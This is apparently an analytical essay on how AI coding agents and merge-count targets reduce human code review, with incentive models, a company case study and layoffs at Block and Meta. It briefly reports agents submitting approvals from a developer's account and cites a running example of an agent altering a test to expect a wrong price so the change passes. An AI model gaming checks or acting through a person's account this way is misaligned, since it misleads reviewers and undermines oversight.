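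The fraction can also be negative, which counts against the model's main result. Reading an agent's code carefully may make the next request to the agent quicker to write and more likely to succeed. Checking then helps merging instead of competing with it, so a target for merged changes would encourage both. This seems most plausible for a developer who works on the same part of a program for months, and least plausible for someone reviewing a stranger's change the day before a deadline.

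The model therefore predicts that rewarding merged changes reduces checking during review, most of all where checking is hard to observe and time is short. A software company that aimed to double its merged changes has since measured how its reviews changed. Without such a target, adopting agents does not seem to eliminate review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that across 718 firms, reviews took longer and drew more comments after the firms adopted agents.

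Few companies pay engineers a fee per merged change. A target, unlike a fee, stops rewarding extra merges once it is met. One developer told Newman and colleagues about having to merge three pull requests a week. A developer who has merged only two by Friday morning is under heavy pressure, but one who merged a third on Tuesday has no reason to hurry and can read code carefully for the rest of the week. As agents get faster, more developers will meet the target early in the week, so a fixed target should discourage checking less. The pressure returns if managers raise the target every quarter, or if they rank engineers against each other, because in a ranking an engineer who stops merging can always be overtaken.

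Holmstrom and Milgrom also point to ways of protecting an unmeasured task. An employer can reward it or reduce the reward for whatever competes with it. Rules can also take the place of rewards. A company that can't measure careful reading can still require a colleague's approval before each merge, though this doesn't ensure that the colleague reads the code. The employer can also separate the jobs, giving strong incentives to people whose work is easy to count and a fixed salary to the others. In software, reviewers would then have no merge target of their own.

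Separation has limits, as the paper partly acknowledges. A company can assign human review to someone else, but the author check belongs to the person who ran the agent, and that person can always be less careful in order to work faster. The paper also concludes that two people should never share responsibility for one task. This fits code review badly because it assumes that two people's efforts simply add up, whereas a second reader is useful for noticing what the first overlooked.

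### When a check pays for the company but not for the developer

A rougher calculation shows how the incentive works for a single change. A developer gains from checking when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *t* × *v*

where *p* is the chance that the change contains a serious fault, *d* is the chance that the check finds it, *L* is the loss that the developer would bear if the fault got through, *t* is the number of hours the check takes, and *v* is the value of an hour of the developer's time. The company can make the same calculation with its own loss in place of *L*.

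All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose one agent-written change in ten has a serious fault (*p* = 0.10), and an hour's check finds half of these faults (*d* = 0.5, *t* = 1). Everything is measured in ordinary working hours, so *v* = 1. If a fault costs the company the equivalent of 40 hours in refunds, complaints and repairs, the check saves 0.10 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 hours on average and takes one, so the company gains from it.

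Most of the 40 hours fall on customer support, the finance team and whichever colleague has to find the fault, not on the developer. If the developer bears a tenth of the loss, or four hours, the check saves them an average of 0.10 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.2 hours but takes an hour, so they skip it. To break even, they would have to bear half of the loss.

A target makes this worse by raising *v*. Suppose the developer is one merged change short, the review period ends tomorrow, and an hour spent on another change is worth three ordinary hours to them. The right-hand side is now 3. Even a developer who bore the entire 40-hour loss would save only 2 hours by checking, so they would skip it too. Making people answer for their faults may therefore fail if the company also sets a difficult enough target. Unless the work really is urgent, an hour is still worth the same to the company as it was last week.

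One practitioner in this position told Lyu and colleagues in an interview, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code." The practitioner said it might eventually explode, but there was no choice except to keep moving. Training that developer to recognize risky code would achieve little, because they already recognize it.

Developers are much more likely to keep doing quick checks than slow ones. Suppose a three-minute look at the changed files finds a fifth of serious faults. For the developer who bears four hours of loss, the look saves 0.08 hours on average and takes 0.05, so it is worth doing. In the shop example, three minutes would be enough to notice that the test now expects the wrong price. But if the target triples the value of the developer's time, the same look counts as 0.15 hours and is no longer worth doing.

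### Leaving the check to the other person

At least two people can check each pull request, the author and a reviewer, and each has a reason to leave it to the other. Suppose each would lose the equivalent of 24 hours if a fault got through, counting embarrassment as well as repair work. If a change has a 10% chance of containing a fault and an hour's check finds half of all faults, then checking alone saves either of them an average of 0.10 × 0.5 × 24 = 1.2 hours, so it is worth doing. But if the author expects the reviewer to find half of the faults anyway, the author's check saves only 0.6 hours, less than the hour it takes, so the author skips it. The reviewer can reason the same way. If each relies on the other, nobody reads the change, although either would have read it if solely responsible.

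Authors do appear to leave the checking to reviewers. In the posts that Baltes and colleagues collected, one reviewer described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code", and another complained that colleagues were using reviewers to evaluate the agent's output and supply its next prompt. An interviewee in the study by Lyu and colleagues thought the person upstream should bear the burden but had pushed it onto the person downstream.

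Reviewers can also pass the work back by assuming that the author read the code or that the tests cover it. One team in the forum posts received 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. At an hour per request, each reviewer would spend five hours a day on review. An interviewee of Lyu and colleagues said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that "people have started to give up."

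A target for merged changes puts more pressure on the reviewer than on the author. The author gets credit for the merge, but the reviewer gets none and loses time they could have spent on their own target. A reviewer who finds a fault also delays a colleague who has a target to meet. That colleague may later review the reviewer's own changes, so the two can easily start approving each other's work quickly as a favor.

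### When skipping is right, and what can restore the check

The same inequality sometimes favors skipping the check, for the company as well as the developer. If the other numbers stay the same, the company breaks even at *p* = 0.05, because 0.05 × 0.5 × 40 = 1. When fewer than one change in twenty contains a serious fault, an hour's check takes more time than it saves on average. Better agents therefore weaken the case for checking every change, and a developer who skips the check because of a target may be acting in the company's interest.

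Checking a change can take more time than it is worth even when the total number of faults goes up. Ten changes with a serious fault rate of 10 percent contain one serious fault on average, while forty changes with a rate of 4 percent contain 1.6, yet none of the forty checks would be worth the hour it takes. Whether the extra changes are worth the extra faults depends on whether they amount to more finished work, which the number of merges does not measure.

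However, the break-even fault rate is lower when a fault would cause a larger loss. If a fault in a change to the payment system could lead to a loss of 400 hours, checking is worthwhile until the fault rate falls below one in 200. So as agents improve, developers have reason to check fewer changes and choose them by risk. A merge target instead leads developers to skip the longest checks first, and those are often the ones on large and intricate changes.

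A company also has to know its fault rate to make this calculation, and it learns the rate partly by checking. If it stops reading agent-written changes because faults have become rare, it may not notice when a new model or an unfamiliar part of the code makes them common again. Reading a random sample of changes would give an early warning in a fraction of the time it takes to read them all. The inequality also covers only faults. A reviewer who finds none still learns how the code works, which would justify some reading even below the break-even point.

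Professional pride can lead developers to check code when narrow self-interest would not. Many of the developers whose posts Baltes and colleagues studied supported the principle "It's not AI's code, it's my code", and some organizations had a written rule that authors may never shift responsibility to AI. A developer who would be ashamed of a bad merge has a larger *L* in the inequality. But pride may protect agent-written code less than code developers write themselves. One of these developers objected to saving an hour on writing code, which they liked, only to spend it cleaning up an agent's code, which they didn't like at all.

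Companies can also trace faults back to people. Orosz argues that an engineer who lets an agent run unchecked is as responsible for the resulting outage as one who crashes the server by deleting two lines by hand. If developers expect to be held responsible for at least half of the loss, checking is worthwhile for them in the example above, as long as no target has raised the value of their time. Fear of blame has some of the same effect even without a formal system, because a colleague who finds the fault can look up who merged it.

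Chance makes tracing faults to developers less reliable than it sounds. Take two developers who each merge 20 changes a month, with the same 10 percent fault rate as before. The one who checks every change lets through an average of one serious fault a month, and the one who checks nothing lets through two. But in about four months out of ten, the careless developer will let through no more than one, and in about one month out of four, the careful developer will let through two or more. A manager who judges by a single month's faults will often blame the wrong person, and would need many months of records to tell the two apart, but can easily see who merged more changes. This imbalance is why Holmstrom and Milgrom advised weak incentives for the task that is easy to count.

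A milder remedy is to keep the count but stop rewarding it. The practitioner who reported the fifteen million lines a month said a rise in the number should be treated as a warning, but a company shouldn't "performance-manage" on it. When Lyu and colleagues put the idea to a wider group of people who build such agents, about two-thirds rated it effective. The remedy works only if employees believe the number has no effect on their ratings, and Amazon's staff did not believe that about token counts.

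Uber pairs the count with a measure of quality, at least for its automated agents. Medisetty lists the number of changes each agent lands and the cost of each merged pull request alongside signals such as the revert rate, the share of changes that someone later undoes. The revert rate should expose an agent that merges more by breaking more, but only if somebody notices the fault and traces it to the change. In the shop, where the test passes and the expired discount still works, the change would count as a success until the finance team looked at June's sales. Even then, a developer might repair the pricing function and correct the test instead of reverting the change, which would leave the revert rate unchanged.

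## A software company that set out to double merged changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company later gave outside researchers its pull request history and logs of AI tool use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) uses these records to track output and review from well before the mandate until the company reached its target.

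The researchers agreed not to name the company, which sells an online customer-support platform to businesses. It has several hundred engineers. The core of its product is a program from 2012, and newer services have been built around it. The company set no limits on AI licenses or tokens and encouraged developers to experiment. None of its employees took part in the analysis or the writing.

The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Few developers used AI coding tools at the start. By the end, about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored changes. Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

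### Comparing developers who started at different times

If a company's developers open twice as many pull requests as a year earlier, AI may be only one of the reasons. Comparing AI users with non-users doesn't isolate AI's effect, because the early adopters at this company opened far more pull requests than their colleagues even before they had the tools.

He and colleagues instead measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and it is "staggered" here because developers started using AI at different times.

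In an invented example, Ana opens 20 pull requests a month, starts using an agent in August, and then opens 30. Ben, who hasn't started using one yet, goes from 10 to 12 over the same period. Ana's output grows by a factor of 1.5 and Ben's by a factor of 1.2, so the design's estimate of the agent's effect is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, a gain of 25 percent.

With hundreds of developers, a regression makes all of these comparisons at once:

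log(*y*ᵢₜ) = *α*ᵢ + *β*₁ × Adoptedᵢₜ + *β*₂ × Postₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *y*ᵢₜ is the number of pull requests that developer *i* opens in month *t*, and *α*ᵢ is that developer's usual level, which keeps a prolific developer's usual output from being attributed to AI. Adopted equals 1 in months when the logs show the developer using an AI tool, and 0 otherwise. Post equals 1 in every month after the mandate. The last term, *ε*ᵢₜ, is the variation the other terms don't explain. Because the outcome is a logarithm, a *β*₁ of 0.11 means *e*^0.11 ≈ 1.12 times as many pull requests, or 12 percent more. In a stricter version, the researchers replace Post with a separate term for each calendar month, which removes the effect of anything that raised or lowered everyone's output that month.

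The design assumes that without the agent, Ana's output would have grown at the same rate as Ben's, an assumption known as parallel trends. Output at the company was flat in the months before developers adopted AI, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, partly because the usual tests often miss real differences in trends, as Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues explain in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022). The assumption fails if a developer takes up an agent because a big project is about to start, since that developer would have opened more pull requests anyway.

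A subtler problem arises once both developers have adopted AI. Suppose Ben starts in December and goes from 12 to 15 pull requests, a 25 percent gain, while Ana improves with practice from 30 to 36. Using Ana as the comparison for Ben treats her progress as a company-wide trend and reduces his estimated gain to 4 percent. Roth and colleagues call such comparisons "forbidden". Newer methods avoid them by comparing adopters only with people who haven't yet adopted AI.

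### A doubling that took ten months

Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests opened per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a 2.09-fold increase. These figures cover all opened pull requests, not just merged ones, and leave out engineers who opened none that month. On the measure in the chief technology officer's email, the increase was 2.31-fold, so the company met its target in the tenth month.

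Little of the increase came with the announcement. In the simplest model, developers opened about 10 percent more pull requests in the months after the mandate, over and above the effect of adopting AI. Even this gain disappears when the researchers add a term for how much each developer had already used AI:

log(*y*ᵢₜ) = *α*ᵢ + *β*₁ × Adoptedᵢₜ + *β* × log(1 + CumAIᵢ,ₜ₋₁) + *θ* × Postₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

CumAI is the developer's running total of AI-written lines up to the previous month, and *θ* is the mandate's remaining effect. With calendar-month terms in place of Post, output rises by about 12 percent when a developer starts using AI and keeps growing with use. The study's main estimate is that, at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026, their output was 1.46 times what it would have been without AI. Without the calendar-month terms, the estimate is 1.72 times.

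Most of the 1.46-fold gain comes from accumulated use, for which the evidence is weaker than for the jump at adoption. On the logarithmic scale, accumulated use supplies 0.27 of the total gain of 0.38, and the jump supplies 0.11. Developers choose how much to use AI, and those who ship more code with it accumulate more AI-written lines, whatever their reason for shipping more. He and colleagues therefore treat the link between accumulated use and output as an association that fits learning by doing but doesn't prove it. The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns, because with a coefficient of 0.025, doubling the running total of AI-written lines goes with less than 2 percent more output.

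The researchers also tracked output each month after adoption and found a gain of 1.51 times at three months and 1.99 times at nine. That calculation adjusts for the mandate but not for each calendar month, so some of the later growth may reflect a company-wide rise in output.

Better models could also explain part of the gain. Anthropic released three major Claude models during the period, while use of the tools was rising steeply, so the researchers couldn't separate the two effects. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Another study gives some reason to doubt that new models alone matter much. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed developers on public GitHub who switched to a newer Claude model. In the week after switching, they merged 2.4 percent more pull requests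 than developers who didn't switch, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A one-week comparison would miss any benefit that takes longer to appear.

The effect of adoption also looks smaller under stricter methods. When the model ignores accumulated use and estimates a single average effect, the estimated gain in output from adopting AI is 42 percent with one term for the mandate and 22 percent with a term for each calendar month. Two methods that exclude the forbidden comparisons give estimates of 18 and 14 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Excluding such a comparison in Ben's case would have made the gain look larger, so the lower figures need some other explanation.

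He and colleagues point to early 2026, when output rose across the company, including among developers who had not adopted AI according to the logs. The newer methods treat this shared rise as a time trend rather than an effect of AI. But 36 of the 113 developers logged as non-adopters had opened at least one pull request labeled as AI-authored, so using them as a comparison group makes AI look less effective than it was.

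The newer methods are also less precise. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, reran 1,430 published analyses and found that the method behind the 18 percent figure has standard errors about 40 percent larger, on average, than the conventional regression. A statistically insignificant result is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect. It is more likely that AI raised output at this company, but the size of the increase is uncertain, and estimates of it depend largely on how much of the company-wide rise in early 2026 is credited to AI.

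### Four checks for gaming the count

He and colleagues looked for four signs that developers had gamed the count, as Goodhart's law would lead one to expect.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten or fewer lines fell from 31 to 22 percent. Pull requests would have shrunk if developers had split their work into smaller pieces. The number of files in each pull request hardly changed. Lines changed per developer more than doubled, from 5,246 to 12,505 a month. Splitting alone can't explain that increase, though wordy AI-written code could account for some of it.

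Developers could also have picked easy tasks, such as updating the outside software packages that a program relies on. The researchers used titles and branch names to sort pull requests into categories. In the model, April 2026 levels of use correspond to 2.1 times as many new features as before, 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.9 times as much maintenance, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. A third of the pull requests fitted no category, and these grew least. Agents write more regular titles than people do, which makes their work easier to classify and may exaggerate the growth in the named categories.

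The rise in bug fixes could also be a bad sign, because a company that ships more bugs has more to fix. Titles don't show whether a fix repairs an old bug or one that an agent recently introduced.

Longer working hours explain part of the gain. The average developer was active on 15.2 days a month after adopting AI, up from 14.1, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. He and colleagues calculate that the extra days account for at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests, but this limit does not include the effect of longer days. The time between a developer's first and last recorded activity also grew, from 4.7 to 5.6 hours a day, although opening more pull requests lengthens this span even if nobody works longer.

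The remaining check is whether developers had to fix AI-authored changes soon after merging them, as would be expected if those changes were worse. Within seven days of merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other work. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which faults would not cause. Developers who had just merged AI-authored changes were busier in general, and the difference between the two figures is too small to be meaningful. The check misses repairs by colleagues and faults that take more than two weeks to appear.

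These results are strong evidence against splitting and busywork, but much weaker evidence about skipped checks. The agent's change to the expired discount code in the online shop, for example, would look fine on all four measures, because it would count as a bug fix of ordinary size, finished in normal hours and with no quick repair afterward.

### Three times the pull requests, half as many reviewers again

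The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, faster than output per developer because there were also more active developers. The number of developers reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person other than the author fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent and overtook the human share within months of the mandate. A pull request can have both kinds of review, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

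The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include written comments. The share of pull requests that received a substantive review, meaning one with at least one written comment, fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share approved without comment stayed at roughly half.

Because volume tripled, a count can rise even as its share of the total falls. The table below applies the study's percentages to an imaginary company that starts with 10 reviewers and 100 pull requests a month.

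| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 10 | 15 |
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With silent human approval only | 50 | 146 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |
| With automated review | 19 | 260 |

The number of substantive reviews grows by two-thirds, mostly because the number of reviewers grows by half. Each reviewer comments on about four pull requests a month in both periods, while their silent approvals rise from about five a month to about ten. The real records show the same pattern. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and their silent approvals roughly doubled.

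Reviewers at this company therefore commented on about as many changes as before, while the additional changes were approved without comment or received no human review. The number of pull requests with no human review rises ninefold in the table, from 11 to 99, even though coverage falls by only 21 percentage points.

A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read it carefully or not at all. But a reviewer who approves twice as many changes, each typically longer, would need far more time to read them as carefully.

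Delays built up in human review. He and colleagues measured the time within which 90 percent of pull requests went from first commit to merge or closure. Across all pull requests, it rose through 2025 to about 66 hours and then fell in early 2026. For those with a substantive human review, it rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The company sped up mainly by sending fewer changes through such review. Late in the period, it also began to let an AI system approve some pull requests automatically.

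### Longer reviews, more comments and a flat revert rate

Some of the study's other results seem to contradict the idea that reviewers were approving agents' work with little scrutiny. After the researchers adjusted for size, AI-authored pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9 percent more human comments.

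But this comparison is between two kinds of pull request in the same month, whereas substantive review fell over time. Both can happen if reviewers become less thorough with everyone's work but still spend somewhat longer on AI-authored changes. The study found that AI-authored pull requests were about as likely to receive a human review as others by the same author in the same month, so reviewers do not seem to have singled out agents' work for less attention. By the end, though, so few pull requests lacked the AI label that there was little to compare.

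The delay also includes hours when the pull request sat untouched. He and colleagues interpret it as greater engagement by reviewers, because reviewers left more comments without more rounds of revision. But a busy reviewer who leaves a comment and returns two days later would produce much the same record. Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms found that a larger share of changes needed revision after agents arrived, so the flat number of revision rounds may be particular to this company.

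The rise in average comments is harder to reconcile with the share of pull requests that drew a comment in a human review, which roughly halved. In the model of each developer's monthly output, one plus the average number of review comments is 40 percent higher in the months after the mandate. A developer whose pull requests used to draw one comment each would now get about 1.8. Adopting AI adds very little to this increase.

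The comments could have been concentrated on fewer pull requests. For example, if four of every ten pull requests once received ten comments in total, and two of every ten now receive 18, the average per pull request rises from 1 to 1.8 while the share with any comment halves. But the average discussion would then have grown from two or three comments to nine, which seems too large an increase to explain the whole difference.

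The two figures also cover different periods. The 40 percent is an average over the ten months after the mandate, while the 21 percent is the final level of substantive review. Comments may have increased in 2025, when the queue was longest, and declined in 2026 as more changes bypassed it. The average also gives each developer equal weight, however many pull requests they open. If a few prolific developers received most of the silent approvals, the company-wide share would drop sharply while the typical developer got as many comments as before. The researchers used medians for the reviewers' own figures because they found that a small number of very active reviewers distort averages.

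The company merged three times as many changes, and developers undid more of them in total. But the revert rate, the share of merged changes that were later undone, stayed flat throughout. This makes an obvious collapse in quality unlikely, because developers would probably have had to undo a larger share if serious faults had become much more common.

A flat revert rate could have several explanations. The reviews that disappeared may have caught few faults, as earlier research on code review suggests. AI reviewers may have caught some of the same faults, or the agents may have introduced fewer. Faults may also have increased, but developers repaired them with new changes or haven't found them yet. The merge rate, which barely moved, is even weaker evidence of quality. Hua found that in a sample of agent-assisted pull requests on public GitHub, authors had merged 95 percent themselves, and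 90 percent had no approval from any other account.

### Volume, the target or a deliberate switch

People still reviewed 68 percent of pull requests at this company. Newman and colleagues summarize a case like this one as a mandate that pushed "AI review to largely replace human review," which is too strong for this company's data. The study by He and colleagues also did not isolate an effect of the mandate on review, because every developer received the same target on the same day, which left no comparison group. The company-wide review figures are before-and-after counts, without the controls that the study applies to output.

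Volume alone could explain much of the change in review. Reviewers who can manage about three written reviews a month will cover a smaller share of code changes as the number of changes grows, whether or not anyone has set a target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open-source AI projects, which have no company target for merges. In those projects, both the share of pull requests with human review and the number of human comments per thousand lines tended to fall as signs of AI use increased.

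The target could have made reviewers less willing to spend time on a colleague's change. The flat number of written reviews per reviewer also fits this explanation, since reviewers with twice as many pull requests might otherwise have set aside more hours for them. To test this, He and colleagues suggest comparing the company with similar ones that adopted AI without an official throughput target.

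The mandate may have reduced review indirectly, even if the target never affected how anyone reviewed. Most developers started using Claude Code in the wave of adoption after the announcement, and the researchers describe the mandate as a catalyst. Without it, the extra pull requests might have arrived more slowly, giving the company time to train more reviewers.

Managers may also have decided that many changes no longer needed human review. The company chose, at least in part, to expand automated review and later to use automatic approval, so the fall in human review coverage may partly reflect deliberate policy rather than neglect. The study doesn't identify which pull requests the company meant to exempt.

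Among pull requests that people reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44 percent to 31 percent, by the study's figures. A policy of exempting easy changes from human review would not explain this part of the pattern, because it would leave people with the harder changes, which should draw more comments. The drop could be harmless if AI reviewers had already raised the points that people would otherwise have made, but overloaded reviewers would produce the same numbers.

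Lighter review may also explain part of the gain in output. Developers who review less have more time to write code, and those who get quick approval can start their next task sooner. He and colleagues deliberately count such changes in practice as part of AI's effect because they came with the rollout. Their 1.46 therefore estimates the combined effect of AI and lighter review, and a company that insisted on careful human review of every code change should expect a smaller gain.

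Other companies may see a smaller gain, because this one had generous budgets and a good deal of new code. In repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent, while in older ones the estimated gain was 12 percent and not statistically significant. The researchers regard their results as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

The review records could understate or overstate how much people checked the code. They leave out the author's own check, so a developer who carefully read everything the agent wrote looks the same as one who read only its success report. They may also count some automated reviews as human. At a financial technology startup described in *Who Approved This?* (2026), agents submitted all 88 approvals that one lead's account gave to engineers' pull requests during one phase of the study. He et al. filtered out known bots and messages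 that followed a template, but an agent that writes an ordinary comment from a developer's account could get past such a filter.

The study also has no records of outages, customer complaints or security problems, and it couldn't use the company's list of reported bugs. So it can't show whether changes that no second person reviewed turned out worse than the rest.

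## Staffing cuts and the time left for review

The company that doubled its merged changes was adding developers at the time. If a company raises output while cutting staff, fewer people have to review more changes, so each change gets less review even if the review rules stay the same.

Suppose a team of ten engineers merges 50 changes a week and gives each one 30 minutes of review. That takes 25 hours a week, or 2.5 hours per person. Coding agents then double the team's output to 100 changes, and three engineers leave. If the remaining seven still spend 2.5 hours each on review, they have 17.5 hours for 100 changes, or 10.5 minutes per change. With the same review time per person, ten engineers would have 15 minutes for each of 100 changes, and seven would have 21 minutes for each of 50.

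The departures shorten reviews only because the remaining engineers take over the leavers' share of the output. The time available per change is the hours each engineer spends on review divided by the number of changes each engineer merges, so the size of the team cancels out. If output had fallen in proportion to headcount, the seven remaining engineers would merge 70 changes a week and still have 15 minutes for each. But a company that justifies a cut with AI usually promises that fewer people will do as much as before, or more.

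The seven engineers could keep their reviews at 30 minutes if each spent just over seven hours a week on them, which is within the usual range in the survey by Newman and colleagues. But that would take more than four and a half hours a week from each engineer's own work, when each already has to merge 14 changes a week instead of five.

The arithmetic also doesn't account for some reviewers being better than others. In the online shop, an engineer who built the discount system would see at once that an expired code should not lower the price. If that engineer has left, a colleague may need most of the 10.5 minutes to find out what the test is for.

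### Why queues grow suddenly

Authors also have to wait for a reviewer. The simplest formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time *W* from submitting a change to the end of its review:

*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

Here *μ* is the number of changes the team can review in a day, and *λ* is the number that arrive. A team that can review 10 changes a day takes 1 / (10 − 8) = half a day when 8 arrive, and 1 / (10 − 9.5) = two days when 9.5 arrive. Arrivals rise by less than a fifth, but the wait quadruples. Backlogs form because changes arrive in bunches and some take much longer to review than others. A team near its limit has so little spare capacity that it takes days to clear a backlog from a single morning.

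Losing reviewers lengthens the wait for review, just as an increase in changes does. If 8 changes arrive each day and the team's capacity drops from 10 changes a day to 8.5, the wait also rises to two days. If capacity drops to 7, the formula no longer applies, because the queue grows by one change every day.

The formula assumes that changes arrive at random and that the team reviews them one at a time from a single queue. Real reviewers work late or take easy changes first, so actual waits will differ. They can also read faster, and they have a strong reason to when the queue is long. With 9.5 arrivals a day, cutting each review from 30 minutes to 25 raises capacity from 10 changes a day to 12 and reduces the wait from 2 days to 0.4. With 8 arrivals a day, the same speedup saves only a quarter of a day.

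Comments also lengthen the queue, because the author revises the change and sends it back for another review. If one review in five ends with a request for revision, 8 new changes a day require 10 reviews a day, which is the most the team can manage, so the backlog keeps growing. Approving a change without comment removes it from the queue permanently. It also pleases an author who has waited two days and may have built further work on the unreviewed code.

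### Block

On February 26, 2026, Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut over 4,000 of its more than 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company", as Kurtenbach (2026) reported for the Associated Press. According to DL News' *Jack Dorsey’s Block slashes 40% of staff in major AI-driven restructuring*, Block had laid off staff in several earlier rounds but had never given AI as the reason.

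Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operating chief, defended the decision in an interview for *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026). She said productivity per engineer had risen by 40 percent since September. If engineering shrank as much as the company did, that gain would not have made up for the departures, because total output would have fallen to 84 percent of its earlier level (1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84). Ahuja said leaders had planned the cuts around keeping Block's platforms resilient and trustworthy, but acknowledged that the remaining employees would take on more work in the near term.

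It is unclear how many of the 4,000 were engineers, but Richard Hesse, a technical lead for two of Block's website-building products, was at first the only member of his team to keep his job. According to SightsIn Plus, he spent days convincing leadership that he could not maintain "critical customer infrastructure" alone, and the company agreed to rehire some of his colleagues. An engineer working alone has no teammates to review his code, so any human review must come from someone on another team who doesn't know the code. Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) counted only about four people back at work by mid-March, in engineering, recruiting and other departments. One of them said Block had blamed the layoff on a clerical error.

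By mid-April, each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to live products as in January, according to a shareholder letter in Block's *Form 8-K* (2026). If engineers spent as many hours on review as before, a change that used to get 30 minutes would get 12. Block relies on automated review to make up the difference. In the first two weeks of April, its in-house agent Builderbot and other AI tools reviewed over 90 percent of proposed changes to live products. Builderbot also made 15 percent of the changes with no human involvement except the final decision to release them. The letter gives no comparable figure for human review. In June, according to Pulse 2.0's *Block*, AI agents helped to write and review nearly all such changes.

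The letter also contains the best evidence that Block could cut staff without making its products less reliable. Incident rates after a change to a live product were down over 70 percent on a year earlier and over 40 percent on the previous quarter, and they kept improving in the two months after the layoffs. If the rates count incidents per change, some of the improvement could come from making more and smaller changes. Block also credits a broader focus on reliability as well as AI. More than half of the quarter had passed before the layoffs, so most of the improvement came while the company still had its full staff. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that reliability collapsed when the engineers left.

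### Meta

Meta planned deeper cuts than it made. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* summarizes a Reuters investigation of Project OT (Organization Transformation), which Mark Zuckerberg and his senior executives devised in January 2026. Under the plan, AI agents would take over much of the daily work, and layoffs in May and a second round of changes in November would shrink many teams, some by up to 60 percent. Zuckerberg stopped planning for November the night before the May layoffs. The company cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its staff, and moved 7,000 people into AI roles in the same week.

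The transfers may have affected review more than the layoffs did. Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, reports that infrastructure and product teams lost 20 to 30 percent of their engineers to AI training data work, on top of the layoffs. Some teams shrank by 30 to 40 percent and struggled with their workloads. Some of the transferred engineers had critical product knowledge that their old teams could not replace.

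The number of code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220 percent in a year. A team that lost 30 percent of its engineers while its changes grew at that rate would have 22 percent of its former review time per change. A change that used to get 30 minutes of review would get less than 7. Major technical and security incidents rose 40 percent, and the time staff spent dealing with them rose 70 percent, which left less time for review. But infrastructure teams had noticed reliability problems as early as March, two months before the layoffs, so the cuts can't be the whole explanation. The figures also don't show whether better review would have prevented the incidents. Meta declined to comment.

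Meta has also reorganized its teams in a way that makes independent review harder. An internal document describes replacing product teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people, in which engineers, designers and product managers share the title "builder". At least 11 units had adopted pods by June. A pod of three might contain at most one person trained to judge another engineer's code.

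Meta describes Project OT as an effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people into priority areas. It says the 60 percent figure applied only to scenarios for certain teams. In July, Zuckerberg told staff that agents had not improved as quickly over the previous four months as the company had expected, though he still expected benefits within three to six months. According to TechSpot, he also wrote that he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year", which does not rule out cuts to individual teams.

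### Whether AI was the cause

Companies have linked many other cuts to AI. In August, the news agency IANS (2026) reported in *Tech Layoffs 2026* that the website TradingPlatforms had counted 163,427 technology job cuts since January, with AI cited as a factor in 91,215. Oracle had cut 25,254 jobs and Cisco 4,000, and the software company Monday.com planned to cut a fifth of its staff. Gonzales (2026), in *Tech Layoffs 2026*, reports that another tracker had counted 196,349 cuts by October 23, but warns that this total includes cuts that companies have only announced and many non-technical jobs.

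"Cited as a factor" is a loose standard for linking layoffs to AI. The headline of the November article *Apple fires hardware programme managers* (Nair, 2026) attributes layoffs at Canva, Microsoft and Zomato to AI "taking over", but its summary mentions AI only as one consideration alongside costs and changing priorities.

Companies have a financial reason to emphasize AI. Block's shares rose almost 20 percent after its announcement, and IANS reports that shares in Cisco and the software company ServiceNow rose sharply after AI-focused restructurings. Stanislava Savisheva, quoted by IANS, says that mass layoffs now make a company look disciplined if it can present them as "some kind of pivot toward AI".

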